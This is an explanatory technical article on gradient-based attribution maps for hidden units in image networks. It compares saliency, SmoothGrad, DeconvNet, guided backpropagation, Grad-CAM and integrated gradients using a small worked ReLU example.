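# Gradient-based relevance maps for hidden units: saliency, integrated gradients and FullGrad compared

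## What does it mean to trace a hidden unit back to pixels?

Attribution methods score each part of a neural network's input by how much it matters to a number the network computes. When the input is an image, the parts are pixels, and the scores form a heatmap, or attribution map, the size of the image. Most research in the field is about explaining class scores, which are an image classifier's outputs for labels such as "dog" or "bus". Researchers also apply these methods to hidden units, which are in the middle of the network, to find out which pixels made a unit active on a given image.

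Gradient-based methods compute these scores from derivatives. The simplest takes the gradient of the number being explained with respect to the pixels and displays its size as a saliency map. Integrated gradients, the method of *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), averages gradients over a series of images leading from a reference image, often a black one, to the actual image. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) proposed FullGrad, which also counts the contributions of the network's bias terms and adds up maps from many layers.

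### Layers, activations and gradients

Each layer of a neural network computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant called a bias to each sum, and passes the results through a nonlinear function. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed while the image varies. A very common nonlinear function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Each unit's output is called its activation, and the unit is active when its activation is above zero.

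A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights, called a filter, at every position of the image. The outputs of one filter form a grid of activations called a channel, and a layer usually has many channels. A hidden unit is any one number inside the network. It can be a channel's activation at one position, the sum of a channel's activations over all positions, or a learned combination of channels.

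The gradient of a unit with respect to the pixels measures how fast the unit's activation changes for a small change in each pixel alone. If the gradient for some pixel is 2, raising that pixel by 0.1 raises the activation by about 0.2. A single backward pass computes the gradient for every pixel, applying the chain rule from the unit back to the image.

A network with three pixels is enough to show all of this:

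- pixels: x = (2, 1, 1)
- first hidden unit: h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
- second hidden unit: h2 = ReLU(x2 − x3 + 0.5)
- unit to explain: u = ReLU(2·h1 − h2 + 1)

On this image h1 = ReLU(2 + 1 − 1) = 2 and h2 = ReLU(1 − 1 + 0.5) = 0.5, so u = ReLU(4 − 0.5 + 1) = 4.5. All three sums are positive, which means that every ReLU passes its sum on unchanged. One can therefore drop the ReLUs and multiply out:

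u = 2(x1 + x2 − 1) − (x2 − x3 + 0.5) + 1 = 2·x1 + x2 + x3 − 1.5

This linear formula is exact for every image close enough to (2, 1, 1) that no sum changes sign. With x3 = 1.1, both the network and the formula give 4.6. With x3 = 2, the sum inside h2 falls to −0.5, the ReLU sets it to zero, and the network gives 5 while the formula gives 5.5.

Large ReLU networks behave in the same way. Each ReLU either passes its sum on or outputs zero, and once the pattern of on and off is fixed, the network only multiplies by constants and adds. A small enough change to the image leaves the pattern unchanged, unless some sum is exactly zero. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore treat such a network as a collection of linear models, each valid in its own neighbourhood of images. Networks with smooth nonlinear functions have no exact linear pieces, but the gradient still gives a first-order approximation near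 the image. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) interprets saliency maps in general this way.

### Two questions about the same unit

Tracing a hidden unit back to pixels can mean finding which pixels made the unit active. The target, meaning the single number to explain, is then the unit's own activation. It can also mean finding which pixels affected a class score through that unit. The target is then the class score, and the unit is one of many routes from the pixels to it. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, define attribution for any target neuron, but note that in classification the target is usually the output for the correct class.

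The answers can differ in sign. Suppose a class score contains the term −3·u. Raising x1 by 0.1 raises u by 0.2, which lowers the score by 0.6, so x1 has positive relevance for the unit but negative relevance for the class. If u had a weight of zero in the score, no pixel would affect the score through u, even though the unit would still be active at 4.5 and its own heatmap would look the same.

With the plain gradient, the map for a single unit and the map for the score through that unit differ only in scale and sign, because the chain rule multiplies the unit's gradient by one number, the score's gradient with respect to the unit. For a whole channel, the two maps can have different shapes, since the score may depend strongly on the channel at one position and hardly at all at another. The shapes can also differ when a method averages over many images, as "conductance" does for attribution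 through a unit (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018, *How Important Is a Neuron?*).

The attribution library Captum has one function, described in Captum's *Neuron Attribution*, that computes the gradient of a neuron's output with respect to the network's inputs, and another that computes conductance through a neuron. Both give a map in the shape of the input, so a reader cannot tell from the map alone which function produced it. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) show the steps separately in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which studies game-playing agents. They score the neurons of the last hidden layer by their relevance to the output and keep those that make up 90 percent of the total relevance. They then compute a separate input map for each remaining neuron, and finally multiply the maps by the neurons' scores and add them up.

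### Choosing the target within a channel

The gradient is computed for a single number, but a channel is a grid of numbers, so one has to pick a position or combine positions, and the choice changes the map. For example, the filter behind h1 adds two neighbouring pixels and subtracts 1. Applying it to the first two pixels of x = (2, 1, 1), and then one pixel to the right, gives a channel with two activations, ReLU(2 + 1 − 1) = 2 and ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1.

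| Target | Value | Gradient for (x1, x2, x3) |
|---|---|---|
| Left position | 2 | (1, 1, 0) |
| Right position | 1 | (0, 1, 1) |
| Maximum over positions | 2 | (1, 1, 0) |
| Sum over positions | 3 | (1, 2, 1) |

Summing over positions gives the middle pixel twice the score of its neighbours only because both positions cover it. Taking the maximum gives the left position's map for this picture, but would give the right position's map for the picture (1, 1, 2). Averaging gives the summed map divided by the number of positions.

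Published work uses all of these. An example in Captum's code selects the neuron at index (4,1,2), which is one channel at one row and column. *Expert identification of visual primitives used by CNNs during mammogram classification* (2018) scores a unit on an image by its maximum activation. Dhamdhere and colleagues sum over all neurons in a filter. Readers therefore need to know which of these the researchers chose in order to interpret a heatmap for "channel 52".

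There is also some dispute over whether a channel is the right thing to explain. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) counted the distinct visual concepts that matched at least one channel in a layer of 256. Replacing the channels with random rotations of them reduced the count by 80 percent, which is evidence for explaining channels rather than arbitrary mixtures. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (Kim, Han and Kwak, 2026) stresses instead that single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. Both can be true, because a channel can match concepts better than a random mixture does and still respond to more than one. One remedy is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), an added network that researchers train to rewrite a layer's activations as a few active features, or latents. Each latent is a single number, the ReLU of a weighted sum of the layer's channels at one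 position, so every gradient method applies to it unchanged.

### Enlarging the activation map

The method that takes the least computation to locate a unit in an image needs only a forward pass and no gradient. A channel keeps the layout of the image, so one can enlarge its grid of activations to image size and lay it over the image. Bau and colleagues did this to match units with concepts. They enlarged each map by bilinear interpolation, which fills the gaps between grid values with weighted averages of the nearest ones, and they centred each value on the area of the image it is computed from. They then kept the regions where the unit's activation exceeded a threshold, set so that only 0.5 percent of positions across the whole data set exceed it.

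*Expert identification of visual primitives* applies the same technique to mammograms and describes the highlighted region as "responsible" for the unit's activation. This claims too much, because an enlarged activation map shows only where the unit was active. The pixels that activated it may lie anywhere in the area that feeds that position, and interpolation spreads each value smoothly over the surrounding pixels whether or not they matter. In the two-position channel above, we cannot tell from the value 2 on the left that x1 supplied twice as much as x2.

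The gap between where a unit activates and which pixels drive it is widest in vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and mix information among all of them from the early layers on. Kim and colleagues show an SAE latent, labeled "Despair", that activates most strongly on an irrelevant patch of background, while attribution highlights a heap of spilled pills elsewhere in the image. One image is weak evidence, but they also compared activation maps with attribution in a quantitative test on such latents. In the first layers of a convolutional network, each position depends on only a few pixels, so an enlarged activation map shows roughly the right location.

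### Theoretical and effective receptive fields

A unit's theoretical receptive field is the area of the image that feeds it, and no change outside that area can affect the unit. A unit in a first layer with 5 × 5 filters has a field of 5 × 5 pixels in each of the three colour channels. Every further layer of 3 × 3 filters adds two pixels to the field's width and height, and layers that subsample the grid make the field grow much faster. In the small network, the field of h1 is x1 and x2, and the field of u is the whole image.

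Most pixels in a unit's theoretical receptive field may have little effect on it. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) define the effective receptive field as the region whose pixels have a non-negligible impact on the unit, and measure that impact by the gradient. They set the gradient to 1 at one central unit and 0 at all others in the layer, then propagate it back to the image.

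The difference comes from the number of paths between each pixel and the unit. Suppose a row of pixels feeds four layers of filters, each two pixels wide, with all weights equal to 1 and no ReLUs. The top unit has a theoretical field of five pixels, which connect to it by 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1 paths. The gradient equals the number of paths, so the middle pixel has six times the influence of an outer one. With more layers, these binomial numbers approach a Gaussian. Its width grows with the square root of the number of layers n, while the theoretical field grows in proportion to n, so the share of the field that is effective shrinks as 1/√n. Luo and colleagues tested this by simulation and found exponents of 0.56 for the width and −0.43 for the share, near the predicted 0.5 and −0.5.

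In a network trained to segment street scenes, units in the top convolutional layer had a theoretical field of 505 × 505 pixels. Their effective field grew during training from about 100 pixels in diameter to almost 150. A disc of the larger diameter would cover about 7 percent of the theoretical area. A second network, trained on 32 × 32 CIFAR-10 images, had a theoretical field of 74 × 74 pixels, yet its effective field did not fill the image. *Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning* (2018), a survey, reports that Zhou and colleagues had also found in 2015 that actual fields were smaller than theoretical ones.

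These sizes depend on a cut-off. In their simulations, Luo and colleagues counted a pixel if its value exceeded about 4.6 percent of the value at the centre. Terminology also varies between papers. *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons* (2017) uses "effective receptive field" for the whole area that can influence a unit, which Luo and colleagues call the theoretical receptive field.

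Both notions help in reading heatmaps. For a target at a single position, any nonzero score outside the theoretical field must be an artefact of the method. Inside the field, a bright centre is weak evidence about the picture, because Luo and colleagues found the same bell shape in networks with random weights. Their theory describes averages over many inputs, so it cannot identify the pixels that drove a unit on one image. Kim and colleagues therefore use the term "instance-specific" effective receptive field for an attribution map of one feature on one picture.

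### Sensitivity and contribution

Even with the target fixed, "Which pixels matter to u?" can refer to sensitivity, meaning how a small change to a pixel would affect the unit, or to contribution, meaning how much of the unit's present value the pixel supplies. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference with a forecast of capital from two investments, C = 1.05·x1 + 10·x2. An extra dollar in the second investment yields almost ten times as much as one in the first. But if $100,000 is in the first and $1,000 is in the second, the first supplies $105,000 of the final capital and the second only $10,000. Ancona and colleagues, like Srinivas and Fleuret, call sensitivity "local" attribution and contribution "global" attribution.

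In the small network, the sensitivities of u to the three pixels are the slopes of its linear formula, 2, 1 and 1. On the image (2, 1, 1), the terms of the formula are 4, 1 and 1, so x1 has both the largest sensitivity and the largest term. The image (1, 5, 5) lies on the same linear piece and gives u = 10.5. The sensitivities are therefore unchanged, but the terms are now 2, 5 and 5, so x1 contributes the least even though u is most sensitive to it.

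A pixel can have zero sensitivity even though changing it has already changed u. When x3 rises from 1 to 2, u rises from 4.5 to 5, but at x3 = 2 a further small change has no effect on u because h2 is off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* treats such cases as a defect of plain gradients.

The value of u can be divided into contributions in more than one way. The pixel terms 4, 1 and 1 add up to 6, and the remaining −1.5 comes from the biases and belongs to no pixel. Dividing 4.5 by what enters u directly is equally exact: 4 comes from h1, −0.5 from h2 and 1 from the unit's own bias. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every attribution method rests on such choices, about what to compare with and how to share out the difference, and that its scores have meaning only relative to them. They cite Krishna and colleagues' comparison of six methods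 on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

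## What does the gradient of a unit show?

Most gradient-based heatmaps start from the gradient of the unit with respect to each pixel, which measures how sensitive the unit is to that pixel. Some methods change how the gradient passes back through the network, and others change how the resulting gradient is processed.

### One backward pass, step by step

A backward pass starts with the number 1 at the unit and works towards the pixels one layer at a time. At each weighted sum, it multiplies the number by the weights. At each ReLU, it passes the number on if the ReLU's sum was positive on this image, and replaces it with zero otherwise. Where several routes meet, it adds the numbers up. In the small network, with x = (2, 1, 1), this works as follows:

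1. The sum inside u is 4.5, so its ReLU passes the 1 on.
2. u has a weight of 2 for h1 and −1 for h2, so 2 arrives at h1 and −1 at h2.
3. The sums inside h1 and h2 are 2 and 0.5. Both are positive, so both numbers pass.
4. h1 has a weight of 1 for x1 and for x2, so each receives 2. h2 has weights of 1 for x2 and −1 for x3, so x2 receives −1 and x3 receives +1.
5. The totals are 2 for x1, 2 − 1 = 1 for x2, and 1 for x3.

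The gradient is therefore (2, 1, 1). That it equals the image is a coincidence.

If the unit is inactive, step 1 gives zero, so the whole map is blank. To find out what keeps the unit inactive, one has to use the sum before its ReLU as the target.

A pixel's gradient is the sum of the products of the weights along each active path from the pixel to the unit. In the small network, x2 has a gradient of only 1 because its path through h2 cancels half the contribution of its path through h1. *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks* (Lim, Jo and colleagues, 2024) writes out whole networks in this form and shows that paths can cancel. In one of its examples, an input raises the output through one hidden unit and lowers it by the same amount through another, so its gradient is zero although both hidden units depend on it. The paper proposes explaining the output with a selected subset of paths.

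### Saliency maps and gradient times input

In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) proposed the saliency map for class scores and noted that gradient-based methods apply to units in any layer. They took the absolute value of the gradient and, for colour images, kept the largest of the three values at each pixel. A small change to a bright pixel in the map has a large effect on the score. They also warned that the map may capture only the most distinctive part of an object.

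Dropping the sign hides the direction of the effect. On the image (0, 0.5, 0.5), h1 is off, h2 is 0.5 and u is 0.5. The gradient is (0, −1, 1), but the saliency map is (0, 1, 1). x2 and x3 therefore look the same on the map, even though brightening x2 lowers the unit's value and brightening x3 raises it.

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) write in *SmoothGrad* that whether to keep the gradient's sign depends on the images. In a set of handwritten digits that are always white, a positive gradient is evidence for the class. For photographs, they got clearer maps by using absolute values. They suggest this is because a white ball on a dark background would have a positive gradient and a dark ball on a bright background a negative one, though both are balls. They also cap the values at the 99th percentile, because a few extreme pixels can otherwise make the rest of the map almost black.

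Gradient times input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value, which converts sensitivity into a kind of contribution. In the small network it gives the pixel terms of the linear formula, (4, 1, 1), which sum to 6 rather than 4.5 because they leave out the biases. The method is closely related to layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which uses fixed rules to distribute the target's value backward through the layers. Wang and colleagues report that one common version of LRP equals gradient times input up to a scaling factor, if one ignores a small term added for numerical stability.

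Multiplying the gradient by the input makes the map depend on which pixel value counts as zero. Smilkov and colleagues give the example of a black ball on a white background. If black is 0, the ball can never appear in the map, however much it matters. The choice of zero also affects objects that aren't black. Subtracting 1 from every pixel of the small network's image, and adjusting the biases so that every unit keeps its value, leaves the gradient at (2, 1, 1) but changes the pixels to (1, 0, 0). Gradient times input therefore changes from (4, 1, 1) to (2, 0, 0). The multiplication also copies edges from the picture into the map, so a map can look sharp even when the gradient contains no edges.

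### Why raw gradients look noisy

Raw gradient maps usually look speckled, with bright pixels scattered over both the object and the background. These pixels may matter to the network, or, as Smilkov and colleagues suggest, the gradient may fluctuate sharply between images that look the same. They moved in small steps from a photograph to a slightly noisy copy that looks identical to people. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the gradient for a single pixel changed substantially relative to the largest gradient in the image.

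ReLU networks can behave like this because their gradient is constant on each linear piece and jumps at the border to the next. In the small network, h2 switches off when x3 reaches 1.5. If x3 rises from 1.49 to 1.51, u rises only from 4.99 to 5, but the gradient jumps from (2, 1, 1) to (2, 2, 0). A large network has many such borders close to any image.

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image:

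SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) · Σ gradient(x + noiseᵢ)

Here n is the number of copies, and each noiseᵢ is a fresh sample of Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. At x = (2, 1, 1.5), the border in the small network, h2 is on in about half of the copies. If the noise is too weak to switch h1 off, the average approaches (2, 1.5, 0.5).

Smilkov and colleagues recommend a σ of 10 to 20 percent of the range of pixel values, though the best level varies with the image. Using more than 50 copies made little visible difference. In a random sample of 200 images, they judged SmoothGrad's maps to be consistently more coherent than those from plain gradients or integrated gradients. They compared the maps by eye, which cannot show whether the pixels that disappeared were irrelevant to the network. They present their explanation as a conjecture and say the improvement could have other causes, such as noise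 affecting some textures more than others.

SmoothGrad also describes the unit's average sensitivity over many noisy copies of the image, which is slightly different from its sensitivity at the original image. Some of these copies have pixel values outside the valid range, and *AdaptGrad* (2024) argues that they add noise of their own to the map. It measures this by the probability of leaving the range, which it finds to be up to about 12.6 percent.

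Adding up saliency within objects can also reduce noise. In their study of game-playing agents, Beylier and colleagues sum it over, for example, all the pixels of the paddle in Pong. Their main results use LRP, but they repeated the key ones with plain gradients and SmoothGrad to check that the results did not depend on the method. Summing loses the detail within an object, and someone has to decide beforehand which objects to label.

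### The deconvolutional network and guided backpropagation

Researchers developed two other methods specifically to display what activates hidden units, and both change the way numbers pass back through a ReLU. The deconvolutional network, or DeconvNet, comes from Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. It starts from one activation, sets all others in the layer to zero, and then repeats three steps until it reaches the pixels:

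- Unpooling: a max-pooling layer keeps only the largest value in each small window of the grid. DeconvNet puts each number back at the position where that largest value was.
- Rectifying: it sets negative numbers to zero.
- Filtering: it applies the layer's filters in reverse.

Simonyan and colleagues showed that DeconvNet computes the same thing as a backward pass for the gradient, except at the ReLUs. Backpropagation passes the gradient through a ReLU only if the ReLU was on during the forward pass, while DeconvNet passes a value back only if that value is positive.

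Guided backpropagation applies both conditions. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) introduced it in *Striving for Simplicity* because DeconvNet did not produce recognisable images for the higher layers of their network, which had no max-pooling. They wanted to block the influence of neurons that decrease the activation of the unit being visualised. They also note that neither method computes a true gradient.

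The table shows the three rules applied to two images, with every rule starting from 1 at u. The original DeconvNet starts from the activation of u instead, which multiplies the whole map by 4.5 for the first image and 0.5 for the second.

| Method | A ReLU passes a number back if | Map for (2, 1, 1) | Map for (0, 0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | its sum was positive in the forward pass | (2, 1, 1) | (0, −1, 1) |
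| DeconvNet | the number coming back is positive | (2, 2, 0) | (2, 2, 0) |
| Guided backpropagation | both are positive | (2, 2, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

On the first image, the backward signal reaching h2 is −1, so DeconvNet and guided backpropagation both discard everything behind h2. This doubles the score of x2, which no longer has a negative path to offset the positive one. It also removes x3, even though raising x3 lowers h2, which in turn raises u. *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), which uses a variant of guided backpropagation, states that a pixel stands out only if some path from it to the unit has active ReLUs and positive derivatives all the way. Wang and colleagues criticise both methods for being unable to show negative influence, but the example of x3 shows that they can also miss positive influence.

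On the second image, DeconvNet gives x1 a score of 2, although h1 is off and a small change to x1 would have no effect. Guided backpropagation gives a blank map for an active unit.

RectGrad, another method in the review by Wang and colleagues, multiplies each hidden unit's activation by the value propagated back to it, and passes that value on only if the product exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of zero, RectGrad is the same as guided backpropagation. A higher threshold also removes weak positive influences.

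Zeiler and Fergus checked some of their DeconvNet pictures by covering parts of the image with a grey square and measuring the total activation of one channel in the fifth layer. The activation dropped strongly when the square covered the region highlighted in the picture. In one image with several objects, the channel depended on people's faces while the class score depended on a dog. These results support the location of the highlighted region in the three images they present, but a square that covers a whole face cannot confirm the fine detail inside it.

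### Why the sharp pictures resemble the image

DeconvNet and guided backpropagation produce much sharper maps than the plain gradient, often with recognisable eyes, fur or lettering. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, found that much of this detail is a partial reconstruction of the input image and has little to do with the target. They proved that in a network with one convolutional layer, random weights and enough filters, guided backpropagation approximately returns the input image regardless of the class chosen.

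An example with a two-pixel patch shows why. The four filters are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), without biases. Each filter occurs twice, once with a weight of +1 in the class score and once with −1. On the patch (1, 0), only (1, 1) and (1, −1) are active.

- The gradient adds the active filters with both signs, so they cancel. With random weights they would not cancel exactly, and what remained would be noise.
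- Guided backpropagation keeps only the active filters with positive weight: (1, 1) + (1, −1) = (2, 0), which is the patch itself, twice as bright.
- DeconvNet keeps all four filters with positive weight, whether active or not, and these cancel too.

For the patch (0, 1), guided backpropagation gives (0, 2), so the result follows the image. Active filters all point roughly towards the patch, because filters that don't are inactive, and their other components average out. Max-pooling makes DeconvNet's result follow the image too, because the largest value in a window usually belongs to an active unit, and DeconvNet passes values back only to the positions of these maxima.

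The averaging works best with small filters. Nie and colleagues estimate that filters of 3 × 3 pixels in three colours need at most about a thousand channels for a close reconstruction. In their experiments, a random convolutional network with 64 filters gave a clearer picture than a random network with 70,000 hidden units and no local filters.

Training changes the reconstruction without making it specific to the class. Trained filters respond to particular patterns such as edges, so the reconstruction leaves out patches without them. In VGG-16, an image classifier, Nie and colleagues kept the trained weights up to the first layer of the fifth convolutional block and randomised all later ones, and the guided backpropagation map stayed almost the same. They also compared the maps for two randomly chosen classes on each of 10,000 images, and these differed far more for the plain gradient than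 for either of the other methods. When they altered a photo of a panda imperceptibly so that the network classified it as "busby", the gradient map changed greatly while the other two hardly changed.

These results are evidence against using guided backpropagation and DeconvNet to explain a class, but they do not show that the plain gradient highlights the right pixels. The plain gradient's maps also differed strongly between classes in a network with random weights, where they are essentially noise. The parameter-randomisation check also compares maps from trained and random weights.

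The evidence is thinner for hidden units. Nie and colleagues argue that any two units in VGG-16's first fully connected layer have almost the same guided backpropagation map, because the weights of two randomly chosen units had nearly identical histograms. This is weak support, since two units can have the same distribution of weights but apply the large ones to different channels. The averaging argument also works only with many filters, so it should apply less to a unit that depends mainly on a few channels. Zeiler and Fergus do report a channel for which DeconvNet's pictures were informative. The image patches that activated it most seemed to have little in common, but the pictures consistently showed the grass in the background.

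A sharp image of an eye in a guided backpropagation picture is therefore not evidence that the unit detects eyes. If the unit's receptive field contains an eye, the lower layers may reproduce it for almost any unit at that position. One can test for this by comparing the picture with those for several other channels at the same position, since only the differences can be information about the unit.

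Beylier and colleagues use the same images throughout an agent's training, so that any change in the maps must come from the weights and not from edges in the image. They also cite a study by Atrey and colleagues in which experiments had verified only 7 percent of interpretability claims. In his doctoral thesis *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2024) found that attribution maps helped people spot biases in simple cases but were of little use in complex ones. One explanation he considers is that the maps show where a model finds something but not what it finds. Guided backpropagation appears to show both, but the reconstruction result means it can't be relied on to show what the model finds.

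### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM stops the backward pass at a convolutional layer and never reaches the pixels. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, use the last convolutional layer, where the channels respond to complex patterns but still keep the layout of the image. For a target y and channels A¹, A², and so on, the method has two steps:

- weight of channel k: αₖ = average over all positions of ∂y/∂Aᵏ
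- map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ · Aᵏ)

The resulting map is the size of the layer's grid, for example 14 × 14 in VGG-16, and is then enlarged to the size of the image. The final ReLU removes positions that count against the target. Without it, the maps sometimes highlighted other objects. Unlike guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM gave clearly different maps for "cat" and "dog" on a picture of both animals. Selvaraju and colleagues also multiply the Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map to get a detailed picture of the right region. The argument of Nie and colleagues implies that the location in this combined picture comes from the target, but much of the detail comes from the image.

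Grad-CAM's target can be any differentiable activation, so it can explain a hidden unit if the chosen layer lies below the unit. If one chose the unit's own layer and summed its channel over all positions, that channel would get a weight of 1 and all others 0, and the map would be the channel's enlarged activation map. However, Selvaraju and colleagues found that maps from shallower layers of a residual network were much less specific to the target.

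Grad-CAM averages the gradient over positions, which causes another difficulty for a unit at a single position. The earlier channel has activations 2 on the left and 1 on the right. If a unit v equals three times the left activation, its gradient is 3 on the left and 0 on the right, which averages to 1.5. The Grad-CAM map is then 1.5 · (2, 1) = (3, 1.5), so the right position gets half the score of the left one although v does not depend on it. Multiplying gradient and activation at each position separately would give (6, 0). Averaging makes more sense for a target that pools the whole grid, as many class scores do. For a single unit, one should at least ignore any part of the map outside the unit's theoretical receptive field.

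### Saturation

All of these methods can miss a pixel that has already had its full effect. A simple example is the one-pixel function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). It rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, with a slope of 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2, the ReLU's input is −1, so the ReLU outputs 0, the function's output is 1 and its gradient is 0. Saliency therefore gives the pixel a score of zero, even though the pixel caused the entire rise from 0 to 1.

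Multiplying the gradient by the input still gives a score of 2 · 0 = 0. Guided backpropagation and DeconvNet both discard the −1 that comes back to the ReLU. Grad-CAM also gives zero if x is a channel's activation instead of a pixel. SmoothGrad gives a nonzero score only if some noisy copies fall below x = 1, which hardly ever happens with a σ of 0.2.

Saturation can affect a hidden unit whenever a pattern in the image raises the unit's activation by switching off something that suppresses it, as x3 = 2 switches off h2 in the small network. The gradient at the actual image then does not show this effect, and one can recover it only by looking at other images, such as those between x = 0 and x = 2 in the one-pixel case.

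## What do integrated gradients add, and what do they depend on?

Integrated gradients (IG) deal with saturation by averaging gradients along a straight line from the reference image, or baseline, to the actual image. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* defines the score of pixel i as

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the target, x is the image, x′ is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image. The integral is the average gradient for the pixel along the path. IG multiplies this average by the pixel's value in the image minus its value in the baseline.

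The paper uses the formula to explain class scores, but it works for any target. *OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026), for example, applies it to a concept's activation inside a vision model, with a black baseline and 50 to 300 points along the path.

### The small network from a black baseline

The images between (0, 0, 0) and (2, 1, 1) are (2α, α, α). The sum inside h1 is 3α − 1, so h1 is off for the first third of the path. The sum inside h2 stays at 0.5, because x2 and x3 rise together.

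| Part of the path | h1 | h2 | Gradient of u | Value of u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α from 0 to 1/3 | off | on | (0, −1, 1) | stays at 0.5 |
| α from 1/3 to 1 | on | on | (2, 1, 1) | rises from 0.5 to 4.5 |

The average gradient is (4/3, 1/3, 1), and multiplying it by the pixel differences (2, 1, 1) gives IG = (8/3, 1/3, 1). Gradient times input gave (4, 1, 1). x1 scores lower with IG because it had no effect on u until h1 switched on. x2's score falls by two thirds because, on the first third of the path, brightening it only raised h2, which lowers u.

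The three scores add up to 4, which equals u(x) − u(0) = 4.5 − 0.5. This property, called completeness, follows from the chain rule. At each point on the path, u changes at a rate equal to the sum of each pixel's gradient times that pixel's rate of change. This rate is −1 + 1 = 0 on the first third of the path and 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 on the rest, so u rises by 6 × 2/3 = 4. IG adds up the same products along the path but keeps a separate total for each pixel.

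IG also gives a sensible answer for the saturated function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2. From a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying by the change in x, which is 2, gives a score of 1, equal to the function's total rise. In the small network, the gradient for x3 is zero on the image (2, 1, 2), but IG gives x3 a score of 1 because brightening it raised u until h2 switched off halfway along the path.

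In practice, one approximates the integral by averaging the gradients at m equally spaced images, which takes m backward passes. For the image (2, 1, 1), the scores sum to 4.5 with four steps, 4.2 with ten and 4.02 with a hundred, while the true sum is 4. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* reports that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5 percent of the true value, and recommends checking the sum and adding steps if the error is too large. A translation model needed 100 to 1,000 steps.

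### What the axioms guarantee

The paper argues for IG from axioms, meaning properties that any attribution method should have. Its reason is that tests on real images cannot separate a fault in the method from odd behaviour of the network. Sarpong and Commey list six properties of straight-line IG:

- Completeness: the scores add up to the change in the target between baseline and image.
- Sensitivity (a): if baseline and image differ in one pixel and the target differs too, that pixel gets a nonzero score.
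- Sensitivity (b): a pixel that the target does not depend on gets zero. For a hidden unit, this includes every pixel outside its theoretical receptive field.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function get the same scores.
- Linearity: the scores for a weighted sum of two targets are the weighted sum of their scores.
- Symmetry preservation: two pixels with interchangeable roles get equal scores if they have equal values in the image and in the baseline.

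Plain gradients fail sensitivity (a), as the saturated function shows. Layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT fail implementation invariance. DeepLIFT uses fixed rules to pass differences from a baseline's activations back through the layers. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out that scores from methods that fail implementation invariance may carry information about the architecture.

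*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* also claimed that only "path methods", which integrate gradients along some path from baseline to image, satisfy completeness, linearity, sensitivity (b) and implementation invariance together. It took this theorem from economics, where the problem is to divide a shared cost among participants. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, found that the theorem does not carry over to networks, because it assumes that costs never fall when demand rises, whereas a network's output can fall when a pixel gets brighter. They recovered the result by adding an axiom that no pixel may get a negative score if the target never falls as pixels move from their baseline values towards their actual ones. They also report that Lerma and Lucas found other single-path methods that satisfy every axiom on the original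 list, so those axioms do not single out the straight line.

### Choosing the baseline

A pixel that has the same value in the image and the baseline always gets zero relevance, because the first factor in the formula is zero. With a black baseline, IG therefore assigns no relevance to black objects, just like gradient times input.

The small network shows how much the choice of baseline matters. From the uniform baseline (1, 1, 1), only x1 changes on the way to (2, 1, 1). The gradient is (2, 1, 1) all along the path, so IG = (2, 0, 0). These scores add up to the change in u, 4.5 − 2.5 = 2, as they should. This map explains why u is higher than on a uniform grey image, while (8/3, 1/3, 1) is equally valid and explains why u is higher than on a black one.

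*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends a baseline on which the target is near zero, so that one can read the scores as shares of the target's value. It also recommends that the baseline contain no signal, because a subtly altered picture of something else could also have a near-zero class score, but its features would affect the map. A black image and an image of random noise would both qualify, though black may give cleaner edges.

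Hidden units can fail the first condition even on a black image. The small network's biases keep u at 0.5, and IG does not assign any of this 0.5 to the pixels. Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, make a similar point about an object detector that outputs boxes and class scores even for a black input. They still use a black baseline, but insist on reading the scores relative to the detector's output on that baseline. For a hidden unit, this means reporting its activation on the baseline along with the map.

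Another reply is to average the maps from several baselines. Lundstrom and colleagues list proposals to combine black and white baselines, to use blurred or noisy images, and to draw baselines from the training images, which are closer to what the network learned from. The averaged scores add up to the target's value minus its average over the baselines. Averaging the two maps above gives (7/3, 1/6, 1/2), which sums to 3, the value of u at the input minus its average of 1.5 over the two baselines.

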